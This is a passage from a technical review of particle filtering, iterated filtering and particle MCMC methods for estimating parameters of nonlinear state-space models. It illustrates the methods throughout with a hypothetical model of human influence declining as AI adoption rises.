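A coup or a change in coding rules can make an annual social index jump. More particles would let the filter calculate the likelihood accurately after such a jump, but the jump may also mean that the model is wrong, for example because it assumes normal errors or too little process noise. Poor parameter values can also make ordinary readings improbable under the model, so a filter may collapse early in a parameter search but work well near the best fit.

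### When every particle dies

Some models give a particle a weight of exactly zero. For instance, if a model counts individuals and the analyst observes the count without error, a particle with 57 survivors gets zero weight when the observed count is 56. If no particle matches the count, the filter has nothing to resample and its likelihood estimate is zero.

Sherlock, Golightly and Lee (2026), in *Robust, partially alive particle Metropolis-Hastings via The Frankenfilter*, tested this on a simulated population that starts at 100 and only declines, with 50 exact counts. Following standard advice, they used 400 particles in the bootstrap filter. They then replaced the last two counts with ones that had probabilities of only about 1 in 4,300 and 1 in 6,700 at the true death rate. At that rate, a filter with 400 particles would have at least one particle matching each of these counts in only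 about one run in 200. The recommended number of particles rose to 10,000, and the time needed to estimate the death rate by particle MCMC rose from 527 to 11,824 seconds.

An existing remedy, the alive particle filter, keeps simulating until a chosen number of particles match the measurement. This can take an extremely long time, so in practice analysts cap the number of attempts and return a likelihood of zero if they reach the cap. This biases the result. With a cap of 10,000 attempts on the altered data, the estimated death rate averaged 2.14 times the true rate, compared with 1.28 times for an exact calculation.

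The Frankenfilter also has a target and a limit, but it handles them differently:

1. If it reaches the target number of matches, it leaves the last particle out of the average. The stopping rule guarantees that this particle is a match, so including it would make the likelihood estimate too high on average.
2. If it reaches the limit first, it averages all the particles it has simulated, including any matches among them.

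This makes the likelihood estimate unbiased. On the altered data, the Frankenfilter took 799 seconds and agreed with the exact calculation. For a series of exact measurements, Sherlock and colleagues recommend a target about equal to the number of measurements. If the filter stops at the limit, the estimate can still be imprecise or even zero, and the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of measurements made at once.

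The disempowerment model doesn't need this protection, because its readings have normal errors, which give every particle a density above zero. A model that treated a seven-point democracy rating as an exact measurement might need it.

### Updating in blocks

A block particle filter avoids collapse by never weighting a particle by all the readings at once. In a model of many countries, it would work like this:

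1. It moves every particle forward with the full model, including any influence of one country on another.
2. It weights each country's part of every particle using that country's readings alone.
3. It resamples each country's parts separately and joins them into new particles, so the French part may come from one old particle and the German part from another.

Each update then involves only three readings, however many countries the model contains. But the method introduces a bias that more particles cannot remove. If politics in Germany strongly affects politics in France, a German reading is also evidence about France, but the block filter doesn't use it. Joining separately resampled parts also breaks up associations between the countries. Park and Ionides warn that block filters don't suit highly interdependent systems and give unreliable estimates near the edges of blocks.

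For the disempowerment model, each country is a natural block. Separate blocks for the economy, politics and culture would discard associations between them that help estimate the coupling strengths, and three readings are few enough that this split is unnecessary.

Localised filters smooth the boundaries between blocks. Crisan and Fausti (2025), in *A localized particle filter for geophysical data assimilation*, use overlapping blocks and let each block draw on all the observations, with less weight on those further away. They then interpolate where the blocks overlap, because joining different particles can leave abrupt jumps. They report negligible error from localisation in simulations of a shallow layer of rotating water. The method relies on distant regions evolving almost independently over short periods. This is reasonable for water but harder to defend for countries, since trade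 and technology connect distant places.

### Guiding particles in small steps

The guided intermediate resampling filter of Park and Ionides uses all the readings together but introduces their information gradually. It divides the time between measurements into short steps, and at each step it does the following:

1. It simulates every particle forward a little.
2. It uses a guide function to estimate how well each particle's current position predicts the coming measurements.
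3. It weights each particle by the ratio of its new guide value to its previous one, and resamples.

By the time the measurement arrives, the particles have moved towards states consistent with it. The guide values in the ratios cancel over the whole run, which leaves only the measurement densities and keeps the likelihood estimate unbiased. Like the bootstrap filter, this method needs only a program that simulates the model.

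The method requires extra computing. Park and Ionides recommend about as many short steps as there are components, so going from 3 components to 30 multiplies the work per particle by about 100. Some exponential growth also remains because the guide function is an approximation, but a good approximation keeps this growth slow. Park and Ionides used the method to study how measles epidemics in forty cities were linked.

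The model must also add process noise throughout the interval. If it added all the noise in the last short step, resampling at the earlier steps would not help, because the resampled copies would stay identical until then. The disempowerment model updates once a year, so an analyst would have to rewrite it with, for example, twelve monthly shocks, each with a twelfth of the yearly variance.

### Estimating parameters with blocks

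Weight collapse also interferes with parameter estimation. In iterated filtering, each particle has parameter values as well as a state, and the filter goes through the data repeatedly, making small random changes to those values. In *Iterated Block Particle Filter for High-dimensional Parameter Learning*, Ning and Ionides (2021) combine iterated filtering with block updates, so that each block resamples its states and parameters using only its own measurements.

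They tested the method on simulated measles data for up to 20 cities, covering 15 years at two-week intervals. They used 80,000 particles, 100 passes through the data and blocks of two cities. Ordinary iterated filtering worked with 20 cities when only the initial conditions were unknown. When each city's basic reproduction number (the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population) was also unknown, its performance began to deteriorate at four cities. The block version consistently found parameter values that fitted the data at least about as well as the true ones.

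With twelve cities, the fit improved as the blocks shrank from four cities to one. Blocks of six cities gave log-likelihoods between about −76,000 and −96,000, far below those for the smaller blocks. Larger blocks should reduce the bias, but in this test the harm from weight collapse far outweighed that benefit.

Ning and Ionides also prove a limit on the error that depends on the size of the blocks and not on the total number of cities. The proof needs extremely strong assumptions. If each city has two neighbours and forms its own block, changing the current state must change the probability density of the city's next state by less than 0.1%. A slow-moving society violates this assumption, because this year's level of human influence largely determines next year's. The simulations are therefore much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

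In the simulations, the block filter avoided weight collapse and reached a high likelihood, but it did not recover the true parameters. With ten cities and all the city-specific parameters unknown, the best fit gave basic reproduction numbers between 7 and 26, although the data came from a model with values of about 30. Estimates of the parameter that controls how people mix within each city were also mostly too low. A low value of that parameter raises transmission when there are few cases, which may have compensated for the low reproduction numbers. Either the data could not separate the effects of the two parameters, or the block approximation hid the difference.

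## Iterated filtering for maximum likelihood estimation

A particle filter estimates the likelihood of one set of parameter values at a time. Maximum likelihood estimation is the search for the set with the highest likelihood. For the disempowerment model, that means searching 18 dimensions using a likelihood estimate that varies slightly from run to run. Standard optimisers compare nearby points, where this noise can easily look like a slope. Iterated filtering gives the particles different parameter values, so a single run of the filter tests thousands of parameter sets against the data.

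### Why fixed parameter values run out

The simplest version treats the parameters as part of the state, giving each particle its own parameter values at the start and never changing them. Particles with good values tend to predict the readings well, so resampling duplicates them. Chen, Gerber and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Organizing State-Space Models with Artificial Dynamics*, trace the idea back to at least 1964 and credit Kitagawa with proposing particle filters for it in 1998. In theory, this method gives the full Bayesian posterior, the distribution of parameter values given the data.

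In practice it suffers from parameter depletion, the loss of distinct parameter values through repeated resampling. Process noise soon separates duplicate states, but duplicate parameter values stay identical, so values lost in resampling are never replaced.

Resampling loses some parameter values even if the readings carry no information. If 1,000 particles have equal weights, drawing 1,000 of them at random with replacement leaves about 632 different ones. After 20 such rounds, only about 88 of the original parameter values remain. Drawing at evenly spaced intervals avoids these random losses, but informative readings still remove values. Chen and colleagues explain that the set soon concentrates on one of the original draws.

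Weight collapse can happen at a single measurement, whereas parameter depletion builds up over the series, even if the weights are fairly equal every year. Using more particles delays depletion but doesn't help much when there are many unknowns. Suppose the data could narrow each of the 18 unknowns to a quarter of its plausible range. Only about one random starting draw in 69 billion would have all 18 values in the right region, so the filter would be selecting from poor candidates from the start.

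### Small perturbations

The usual fix is to add a small random change to each particle's parameter values at every measurement. Copies of the same particle then have different parameter values, and the filter can reach values that were not in the initial sample.

Perturbing the parameters loses information, because the filter is then fitting a model whose parameters drift, and in such a model old readings are less informative about the current values. Suppose that one reading a year measures a parameter directly, with an error standard deviation of 1. After 20 years, the estimate of a fixed parameter would have a standard error of 0.22. If the filter perturbs the parameter each year with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error never falls below about 0.43, which is what five or six readings of a fixed parameter would give.

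Liu and West proposed a partial remedy in 2001. Before adding noise, their method moves every particle's parameter values slightly towards the average across particles, just enough for the noise to restore the original spread. This preserves the mean and variance, but relies on the parameter values being roughly normally distributed. In *Inference for dynamic and latent variable models via iterated, perturbed Bayes maps* (2015), Ionides, Nguyen and colleagues tested a simplified version on a problem where the plausible values lie along a curve. With a setting in the range that Liu and West recommend, eight runs gave closely matching but badly biased results. Much smaller perturbations removed most of the bias but made the results differ between runs.

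### The IF2 algorithm

The 2015 paper's own method, IF2, accepts the loss of information within each run and then removes it by repeating the run with smaller and smaller perturbations. The analyst chooses a number of particles, a number of passes through the data and a starting set of parameter values, known as the parameter swarm. Each pass works like this:

1. **Start.** IF2 perturbs each particle's parameter values and draws a starting state that fits them.
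2. **Perturb.** Before each measurement, it perturbs the parameter values again.
3. **Simulate.** It moves each particle's state forward using that particle's own parameter values.
4. **Weight.** It computes the density of the actual reading for each particle.
5. **Resample.** It draws particles in proportion to their weights, copying the state and the parameter values together.
6. **Restart.** After the last measurement, it discards the states, keeps the parameter swarm as the start of the next pass, and shrinks the perturbations.

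In the disempowerment model, one particle might have a coupling of 2.0 from the economy to politics and another a coupling of 0.5. If economic influence falls and politics barely changes, the second particle will usually predict the next political reading better and be copied more often. Steps 2 to 5 are a bootstrap filter with one extra line, so IF2, like the bootstrap filter, needs only a program that simulates the model.

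Ionides and colleagues typically used 100 passes and reduced the standard deviation of the perturbations from 0.1 to 0.01, about 2.3% per pass. Analysts usually log-transform parameters that must be positive, such as the noise sizes, so that no perturbation can make them negative. The R package pomp, which includes IF2, returns the average of the final swarm as the estimate.

Carrying 18 extra numbers need not cause weight collapse, because collapse depends mainly on how much information arrives at once, and the extra numbers add no readings. In a cholera model, Ionides and colleagues found that the perturbations reduced the average effective sample size by 5% at the best parameter values and raised it by 13% at a worse set.

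The last pass still includes some perturbation, so it gives the likelihood of a slightly different model. The analyst has to run an ordinary particle filter at the final estimate to get the right one. Stocks starts ten searches from random points, runs ten filters with 1,000 particles each at each final estimate, and keeps the estimate with the highest average log-likelihood. Several starting points are necessary because a search can get stuck on a local peak.

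### Initial values

IF2 perturbs parameters that describe the starting state only at the start of each pass. In most models these parameters affect a particle only through its first state, so perturbing them later would add noise that no observation could correct. In their cholera example, Ionides and colleagues made these perturbations twice as large as those for other parameters.

The coupling terms in the disempowerment model depend on how far each domain has moved from its initial level, so the initial values affect every year's change. Each particle therefore has to carry its own initial values throughout the pass. Resampling leaves fewer distinct initial values as the pass goes on, as it does with fixed parameters, but the next pass starts by perturbing them again.

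### How the 2006 version differed

Ionides, Bretó and King introduced iterated filtering in 2006, in a form now known as IF1. It also perturbs parameters and filters the data repeatedly, but it carries a single parameter estimate from one pass to the next and uses the perturbed particles to work out which direction increases the likelihood.

Ionides, Bhadra and colleagues (2011), in *Iterated Filtering*, explain why this works. For a single parameter θ, perturbed with variance τ², the slope of the log-likelihood is approximately

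(weighted average of the perturbed values − θ) / τ².

Suppose the current estimate is 2, the perturbations have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average after weighting is 2.003. Dividing the shift by the variance of the perturbations gives an estimated slope of 0.003 / 0.01 = 0.3, so IF1 would increase the estimate. However, with 1,000 particles the average has a random error of about 0.003, as large as the shift. Perturbations a tenth of the size would make the shift 100 times smaller but the random error only 10 times smaller. IF1 reduces this error by averaging over many passes.

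Ionides and colleagues compared IF1, IF2 and particle MCMC (a Bayesian method that runs a complete particle filter for each set of parameter values it tries) in the 2015 paper. Their first test had two parameters and 100 pairs of readings. One reading in each pair measured exp(θ₁) with an error standard deviation of 10, and the other measured θ₂exp(θ₁) with an error standard deviation of 1. The data therefore determine the product well and each parameter poorly, which leaves a long, curved ridge of almost equally good values. They ran each method 30 times on the same data, with these results:

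- None of the 30 IF1 runs came close to the maximum.
- Almost all the IF2 runs ended in the region of highest likelihood.
- The particle MCMC runs ended at points spread sensibly over the plausible region, but each run explored that region poorly, even with 100 times as much computing.

IF1 has trouble with curved ridges because its update relies on averages. For example, (0, 2.72) and (2, 0.37) both give a product of 2.72, the true value, but their average, (1, 1.54), gives 4.19, which is about 15 standard errors too high. Averaging the final IF2 swarm does less harm because its members are close together by then.

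The second test was a model of cholera in historic Bengal, with about 600 monthly death counts. Ionides and colleagues ran 100 searches from random starting points, each with 10,000 particles and 100 passes. IF2 usually reached a higher likelihood than IF1. The likelihood was too low to fit on their graph in 15 cases for IF1 and 2 for IF2. Particle MCMC failed to converge even when it started at the best known estimate and used 30 times as many simulation steps as an IF2 search.

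That failure is weaker evidence against particle MCMC than it looks. Tan, Abkemeier and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Differentiation for Inference on Partially Observed Markov Process Models*, got it to work on a cholera model of the same form by using preliminary runs to tune its steps. Computing time also matters less for annual data. An IF2 search with 10,000 particles and 100 passes over 20 years simulates 20 million years of the disempowerment model, compared with 600 million months in the cholera test, so an analyst could use a much less efficient method.

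### Updating repeatedly on the same data

The theory behind IF2 starts from what happens without perturbations and with unlimited particles. Each pass would then be a Bayesian update, which multiplies the density of the swarm by the likelihood and rescales it. The next pass uses the same data again. After M passes, the density is proportional to

f(θ) × L(θ)ᴹ,

where f is the density of the starting swarm. If one parameter value has twice the likelihood of another, its advantage grows to about 1,000 to 1 after ten passes. The swarm converges to the maximum likelihood estimate, and the starting density stops mattering as long as it did not exclude that point. Lele and co-authors had already used this trick, under the name data cloning, in 2007.

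The same process means that the spread of the swarm no longer measures uncertainty about the parameter, as the spread of a Bayesian posterior would. If the likelihood is Gaussian, the data determine a parameter with a standard error of 1, and the swarm starts very wide, one pass leaves a spread of about 1, which is the correct uncertainty. A hundred passes leave a spread of 1 / √100 = 0.1, because the algorithm treats the one series as a hundred independent series with identical values. The statistical uncertainty is still 1, since no data have been added.

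Perturbations stop the swarm from shrinking to a point. Ionides and colleagues show that, for a Gaussian likelihood with standard error s and a constant perturbation with standard deviation σ applied once per pass, the swarm's spread settles at approximately √(σs). With s = 1 and σ = 0.01, the spread is again 0.1. It therefore depends as much on the analyst's choice of σ as on the data.

The same calculation explains why the perturbations start large. Once the spread has settled, each pass covers roughly σ / s of the remaining distance to the maximum. With s = 1, that is about 10% per pass for σ = 0.1 and 1% for σ = 0.01. Large perturbations therefore move the swarm near the maximum faster, and shrinking them afterwards locates the maximum more precisely.

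Poorly determined parameters are harder to find. If s = 5, a perturbation of 0.1 closes only about 2% of the distance to the maximum per pass, so searches from different starting points may stop at different values. This can happen because the data hardly distinguish between those values, even though it may look like a fault in the algorithm.

### What the convergence proofs cover

Ionides and colleagues prove that with perturbations of constant size the swarm settles into a stable distribution, which concentrates on the maximum as the perturbations get smaller. Their proof assumes that the measurement density stays above some positive number for every possible state. Normally distributed measurement errors violate this assumption unless the state has a limited range, because the density of a reading approaches zero as the state gets farther from it.

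Chen and colleagues found the existing guarantees unconvincing and proved convergence under weaker conditions. They treat the repeated data as one endless series and let the perturbations shrink gradually to zero. Their recommended version differs from ordinary IF2 in three main ways:

- It usually perturbs the parameters only when it resamples, which loses less information.
- The standard deviation of the perturbations shrinks in proportion to 1 / √t, where t counts all the measurements processed so far. The variances then add up to infinity, so the swarm never loses the ability to reach distant values.
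- It can average the estimates from many passes, after discarding the early ones.

The averaging may be important for short societal series. If the data are similar throughout, the estimate can improve steadily within a pass. If they have a trend, Chen and colleagues warn that the estimate may move in a sawtooth pattern, because the later measurements shift it in one direction and the start of the next pass reverses the shift. This would probably happen with a series in which AI adoption rises from zero, since the early years contain almost no information about its effect.

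The disempowerment model doesn't quite meet the conditions of their theorem for a finite number of particles. The theorem requires a single bounded region that the state has at least some minimum probability of entering at the next step, wherever it is now. The log-odds of human influence are unbounded, and from a very distant value they have almost no chance of returning within a year. Restricting them to between −10 and 10 would meet this condition and exclude only influence levels within 0.005 percentage points of 0 or 100%.

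For a 20-year series, the theory gives some assurance that iterated filtering, with enough passes and particles, will find the parameters that best fit those 20 years. It does not give the number of particles needed, because the error bound contains an unknown quantity that can change with the number of passes. It also does not establish how close the best-fitting parameters are to the true ones.

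### Intervals from the profile likelihood

The profile likelihood gives an uncertainty interval that does not depend on the spread of the swarm. It is the highest likelihood attainable at each fixed value of one parameter, with all the others re-estimated. To profile the coupling from the economy to politics, an analyst would do the following:

1. Fix the coupling at a value such as 0.
2. Run several IF2 searches over the other 17 unknowns.
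3. Estimate the likelihood of the best result with an ordinary particle filter.
4. Repeat this for other values of the coupling and plot the results.

The approximate 95% interval contains every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. Re-estimating the other unknowns is essential, because a different direct effect of adoption may compensate for a wrong coupling. Profiling all six couplings at 20 values each, with ten searches per value, takes 1,200 searches.

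Monte Carlo error makes the plotted points uneven, and a lucky estimate can move the peak. The Monte Carlo adjusted profile, which Ionides and others published in 2017, deals with this by fitting a smooth curve through the points. The curvature near the peak gives the statistical standard error, and the scatter of the points shows how far random error may have moved the peak. Adding the two variances gives a wider interval. For a quadratic profile, this is the same as multiplying the cutoff of 1.92 by

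1 + (Monte Carlo standard error / statistical standard error)².

If the statistical standard error is 0.8 and the Monte Carlo standard error is 0.4, the cutoff rises to 2.40 and the interval becomes about 12% wider.

Stocks applied the method to a simulated epidemic with 10,000 people and 50 weekly case counts. The adjusted intervals contained the true values of both unknown parameters. This example shows the whole procedure working on a modest amount of data, but one simulated data set cannot show how often such intervals contain the true values.

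The next table gives three invented profiles for the coupling from the economy to politics. Each entry is the log-likelihood relative to the maximum.

| Coupling | Sharp profile | Flat profile | Flat on one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −12.5 | −0.3 | −6.0 |
| 0 | −3.1 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | −3.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | −12.5 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The sharp profile gives an interval from about 0.4 to 3.6, which excludes a coupling of zero. In the flat profile, every value in the table is within 1.92 of the maximum, so a strong downward spiral, no link, and a public that responds to economic losses by increasing its control over government would all fit about equally well. The last profile excludes zero but sets no upper limit within the range shown, so the data would support a link but would not determine its strength.

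The swarm's spread would hardly show the difference between the first two cases. Their standard errors are 0.8 and 5, but with a perturbation of 0.01 per pass, the swarm would settle at spreads of about 0.09 and 0.22. An analyst who mistook the second spread for a standard error would report a coupling of 2 with an interval of about 1.6 to 2.4, when the data are consistent with anything from about −8 to 12.

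Monte Carlo error can also make a flat profile look peaked. Rerunning the particle filters with more particles is a good test, because it removes false peaks.

### Climbing the last few units with gradients

The Monte Carlo adjustment does not correct searches that stop below the maximum. If IF2 reaches the maximum when the coupling is fixed at 2 but stops three log-likelihood units short when it is fixed at 0, the profile will wrongly exclude 0. Tan and colleagues found that IF2 often stopped well short of the maximum in a cholera model for Dhaka, and that even with much longer searches it was difficult to get within about two log-likelihood units of it.

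The solution uses automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every step of a program to calculate the slope of its output. This normally fails on a particle filter because resampling makes the likelihood estimate jump. Even with the same random numbers, a tiny change in a parameter can change which particle is selected.

Tan and colleagues keep the resampling choices fixed and give each particle a correction factor, which is the measurement density at a nearby parameter value divided by the density at the current value. The factor equals 1 at the current value, so it leaves the likelihood estimate unchanged, but its slope is not zero and accounts for the parameter's effect on resampling. The factors build up over the series and make the calculated slope noisy. The method can reduce this noise by gradually discounting older factors, but this introduces some bias.

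Gradient searches from random starting points often failed because they got stuck at local peaks or flat points. Tan and colleagues therefore used IF2 to find the right region, then used gradients to search for the maximum within it. They compared this combination with IF2 alone in 100 searches over 23 parameters. The table gives the log-likelihoods for their best discount setting.

| Method | Best, about 15 minutes | Median, about 15 minutes | Best, about 60 minutes | Median, about 60 minutes |
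|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF2 alone | −3749.0 | −3754.2 | −3746.0 | −3752.6 |
| IF2, then gradients | −3743.7 | −3744.4 | −3743.5 | −3744.0 |

The medians are the better comparison because the best of 100 noisy results tends to be too high. A typical IF2 search ended about ten log-likelihood units below the combined method, several times the cutoff for a 95% interval. Earlier researchers had reported maximum log-likelihoods for this model of −3793.4 in 2008, −3768.6 in 2015 and −3748.6 in 2016. The values rose because the searches improved, so comparing this model with a rival using the 2008 figure would have underestimated its maximum log-likelihood by about 50 units.

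Gradients are easier to estimate from a short series. Without discounting, the bound that Tan and colleagues derive for the squared error of the gradient estimate grows with the cube of the number of measurement times. All else being equal, the bound is 27,000 times smaller for 20 annual measurements than for 600 monthly ones. An analyst with annual data could therefore probably avoid discounting and the bias it causes.

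The simulator's output must also vary smoothly with its parameters when its random numbers stay fixed. The disempowerment model meets this requirement because each year's log-odds are a smooth function of the parameters and a few normal draws. A simulation of individual voters who switch parties, or firms that close, usually would not meet it, because a small change in a parameter could abruptly change which voters switch or which firms close. IF2 would still work on such a model.

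## Particle MCMC for Bayesian estimation

Iterated filtering finds one best set of parameter values, and the analyst must then profile the likelihood to learn how uncertain each value is. Particle MCMC estimates that uncertainty directly. It is a Bayesian method, so it starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible the analyst considers different parameter values before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior density p(θ) by the likelihood L(θ) and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data. For the disempowerment model, the posterior is a joint distribution over all 18 unknowns, from which the analyst can compute, for example, the probability that the coupling from the economy to politics is positive.

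No formula exists for such a posterior, but the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm can draw samples from it. From the current values θ, the algorithm proposes nearby values θ′ and accepts them with probability

min{1, p(θ′)L(θ′) / [p(θ)L(θ)]}.

If it rejects them, it counts the current values again. The resulting sequence is a Markov chain, and in the long run it spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. (This version of the formula assumes that a jump from θ to θ′ is as likely to be proposed as the reverse.)

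### Running a filter at every step

The acceptance probability requires L(θ), which a particle filter can only estimate. Andrieu, Doucet and Holenstein proposed in 2010 to use the estimate as if it were the true value. Fearnhead and Sherlock describe their algorithm, particle marginal Metropolis–Hastings (PMMH), which repeats these steps:

1. **Propose.** It draws new parameter values θ′ near the current ones.
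2. **Filter.** It runs a complete particle filter at θ′, with fresh random numbers, to get a likelihood estimate L̂′.
3. **Accept or reject.** It accepts θ′ with probability min{1, p(θ′)L̂′ / [p(θ)L̂]}, where L̂ is the stored estimate for the current values.
4. **Store.** If it accepts, it stores θ′ and L̂′. If it rejects, it keeps θ and the old estimate L̂, without running the filter there again.

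For example, if the prior density is the same at the current and proposed parameter values, and the log-likelihood estimates are −52 for the current values and −53 for the proposed ones, PMMH accepts the proposal with probability exp(−1), or about 37%.

The sampler explores slowly if its jumps are tiny, but large jumps usually land on poor values. A common rule of thumb sets the standard deviation of the jumps to 2.56/√d times that of the posterior, where d is the number of parameters. With 18 unknowns, that is about 0.6 posterior standard deviations. The analyst has to estimate the posterior's spread from a preliminary run.

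PMMH can also sample the hidden states. At the end of each filter run, it picks one particle with probability proportional to its weight and traces that particle's ancestors back to the start. The accepted paths and parameter values are draws from their joint posterior. In the disempowerment model, they would show how uncertain the estimate of human influence is for each past year, allowing for uncertainty about the couplings.

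### Why a noisy likelihood still gives the exact posterior

One might expect errors in L̂ to distort the posterior. They don't, because L̂ is unbiased. The proof treats the filter's random numbers as extra unknowns. Let u stand for all the random numbers in one filter run, r(u | θ) for their density, and L̂(θ, u) for the estimate they produce. Now define a joint density for θ and u:

π(θ, u) ∝ p(θ) × L̂(θ, u) × r(u | θ).

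Suppose an ordinary Metropolis–Hastings algorithm samples from this density, proposing θ′ as before and drawing u′ from r(u′ | θ′). Its acceptance ratio is

[p(θ′) L̂(θ′, u′) r(u′ | θ′) × r(u | θ)] / [p(θ) L̂(θ, u) r(u | θ) × r(u′ | θ′)].

The last factor in each half corrects for how likely the algorithm is to propose those random numbers. Every r cancels, which leaves the PMMH ratio. PMMH is therefore an ordinary Metropolis–Hastings algorithm for the pair (θ, u), with no approximation in it. Keeping only the parameter values amounts to integrating over u:

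∫ p(θ) L̂(θ, u) r(u | θ) du = p(θ) × (average of L̂ at θ) = p(θ)L(θ).

This is the posterior, apart from the rescaling. The result holds for any number of particles, but with too few particles the chain may take impractically long to converge.

The proof also shows why PMMH must keep the old estimate after a rejection. The chain's current state is the pair (θ, u), and the stored L̂ is the estimate computed from that pair. Running the filter again at θ would change u without an acceptance step, and the chain would no longer sample from π(θ, u).

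### How a lucky estimate makes the chain stick

If a filter run greatly overestimates the likelihood, the chain keeps that estimate and compares later proposals with it, so it may reject many in a row. Fearnhead and Sherlock call this stickiness. It does not bias the long-run result, but a sticky chain yields few distinct parameter values for a given amount of computing, so its Monte Carlo error is large.

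A simple calculation shows how quickly the problem grows. It assumes that errors in the log-likelihood estimate are normal, with the same variance at every parameter value, and that each proposed value is as good as the current one, so every proposal would be accepted if the likelihood were exact.

| Variance of the log-likelihood estimate | Proposals accepted | Average stay after a lucky estimate |
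|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 5 iterations |
| 4.4 | 14% | 80 iterations |

A lucky estimate here is one standard deviation above the average of the estimates that the chain stores. The variance of 4.4 comes from the volatility model that Fearnhead and Sherlock ran with 50 particles. Their chain visibly stuck with 50 particles and stuck much less with 100.

More particles reduce the variance but make every iteration slower. Two groups studied this trade-off in 2015 by different methods and reached similar advice, which is to choose a representative parameter value and use enough particles to bring the variance there to about 1. Sherlock and colleagues give the usual range as 1 to 2 and point out what it assumes:

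- The variance must fall in inverse proportion to the computing time.
- The estimate must never be zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Where zeros can occur, they recommend using the variance of L̂ itself, divided by the square of its mean, and aiming for 1 to 2 or slightly above 1.

The representative value matters too, because a filter often gives noisier estimates at parameter values that fit badly. A chain that starts far from the best values can get stuck before it reaches them. The Frankenfilter helps because it simulates more particles when few of them match the data. Sherlock and colleagues report that it typically makes PMMH at least two to three times more efficient than it is with standard filters.

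None of this should be a serious problem for a short annual series with ordinary readings, because a thousand particles would probably keep the variance far below 1.

### When the transition density is known

PMMH needs only a program that simulates the model. In the disempowerment model, each year's log-odds also have a normal density with a known formula, so general software such as Stan can sample the 18 parameters and 60 hidden values together, using the slope of their joint density to choose good jumps. Fearnhead and Sherlock note that such gradient methods fail if the states are discrete or the transition density has no formula. An analyst simulating individual firms and voters would probably need PMMH.

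Particle Gibbs, another form of particle MCMC, alternates between updating the hidden path and updating the parameters given that path. To update the path, it runs a particle filter that always keeps the current path as one of its particles. It explores slowly when the path and the parameters depend strongly on each other. For instance, a smooth path implies little process noise, which in turn allows only smooth paths, so neither can change much at a time. PMMH avoids this by changing both together.

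### Updating the posterior each year with SMC²

When a new year of data arrives, PMMH has to start a new chain. SMC², which Chopin, Jacob and Papaspiliopoulos introduced in 2013, updates the existing posterior sample. Golightly, Heaps and colleagues (2025), in *Nested ensemble Kalman filter for static parameter inference in nonlinear state-space models*, set out how it works. It draws a large number of parameter sets from the prior and gives each one its own particle filter. At each new measurement, it does the following:

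1. It advances every filter by one step. Each filter estimates the density of the new reading under its own parameter values.
2. It multiplies the weight of each parameter set by that estimate.
3. If the effective sample size of the parameter sets has fallen below a threshold, such as 40% of their number, it resamples them together with their filters.
4. After resampling, it gives each parameter set one or more PMMH steps, which may replace it with new values.

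Resampling alone would leave few distinct parameter values. The PMMH steps restore variety without distorting the posterior, whereas the random perturbations in iterated filtering change the model slightly.

The fourth step takes a lot of computation because each proposal requires running a filter from the first measurement to the latest. With M parameter sets and N particles in each filter, one round of proposals after t measurements takes tMN simulated steps. For the disempowerment model in year 20, a thousand parameter sets with a thousand particles each would take 20 million simulated years, as many as one IF2 search.

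Golightly and colleagues reduce the cost by replacing the inner particle filters with ensemble Kalman filters. These also simulate many copies of the state, but they shift every copy towards the reading instead of weighting and resampling. This avoids weight collapse, but the size of the shift depends on a normal approximation, so the posterior is no longer exact. They compared the two methods on simulated data, using a desktop computer:

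| Model | Measurement times | SMC²: particles and run time | Nested ensemble filter: copies and run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey, only prey observed | 20 | 88; 9 minutes | 20; 2 minutes |
| Lorenz 96 system, 5 variables | 30 | 450; 56 minutes | 128; 14 minutes |
| Lorenz 96 system, 10 variables | 30 | 4,762; 46 hours | 249; 2.5 hours |

The last row comes from single runs with 5,000 parameter sets, and the other rows are averages over 50 runs with 1,000 parameter sets each. In the first test, the approximation made two of the three parameter estimates about 1% and 2% too low, which is a small error given the fourfold gain in speed.

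The real-data example, the spread of the oak processionary moth in two London parks, resembles the disempowerment problem more closely. The data are one count per park per year from 2013 to 2024. The model has five unknown parameters, including two coupling strengths, which describe how much an infestation in one park adds to the pressure on the other. With 20,000 parameter sets, ordinary SMC² would have needed about 5,000 particles in each filter, more than the available computing resources allowed, while the nested ensemble filter needed 85 copies.

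The fitted moth model reproduced the 24 counts, and an intermediate method gave a similar posterior. That agreement suggests that the computation worked, but it doesn't establish that 24 counts are enough to determine the couplings. Golightly and colleagues had also fixed the starting state and assumed that process noise was small relative to observation noise.

### Tests on highly nonlinear models

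Some researchers avoid the full likelihood and compare only selected features of the data, such as averages, correlations between years and the number of peaks. Two methods of this kind are common:

- **Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC)** simulates data sets and keeps the parameter values whose simulated features are close enough to the real ones.
- **Synthetic likelihood** simulates many data sets at each parameter value, fits a normal distribution to their features, and uses its density at the real features in place of the likelihood.

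Fasiolo, Pya and Wood (2016), in *A Comparison of Inferential Methods for Highly Nonlinear State Space Models*, tested these methods against PMMH and iterated filtering. They focused on chaotic or nearly chaotic models, in which a tiny change in a parameter soon produces a very different path. In one population model, lowering the log growth rate from 3.8 to 3.799 shifted the peaks and troughs within fifteen steps.

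Without process noise, the likelihood of such a model has a great many peaks. Enough process noise smooths it into a single peak. As the process noise in the population model decreased, the average log-likelihood estimate from the particle filter fell from −65 to −140, while the true value stayed near −70. A search that relies on these estimates will avoid low-noise parameter values even if they are right. Researchers may then conclude that the system is stable and noisy merely because the filter works best for parameter values that describe such a system.

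With enough process noise, the particle methods were clearly more accurate. Fasiolo and colleagues fitted five simple models to 50 simulated series each, with 50 time points per series. PMMH and iterated filtering (the older IF1 version) consistently had smaller errors than the two feature-based methods, for a similar number of simulations. However, their PMMH chain stuck so badly that they re-estimated the current likelihood at every step, so they did not test the exact algorithm.

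PMMH did less well on real data from laboratory blowflies. The populations rose and fell in cycles, and the aim was to determine whether the flies' biology or random shocks drove them. Synthetic likelihood pointed to biology in all four experiments. In two of them, PMMH gave estimates closer to the parameter region where shocks drive the cycles, and simulations from its fitted model looked little like the data.

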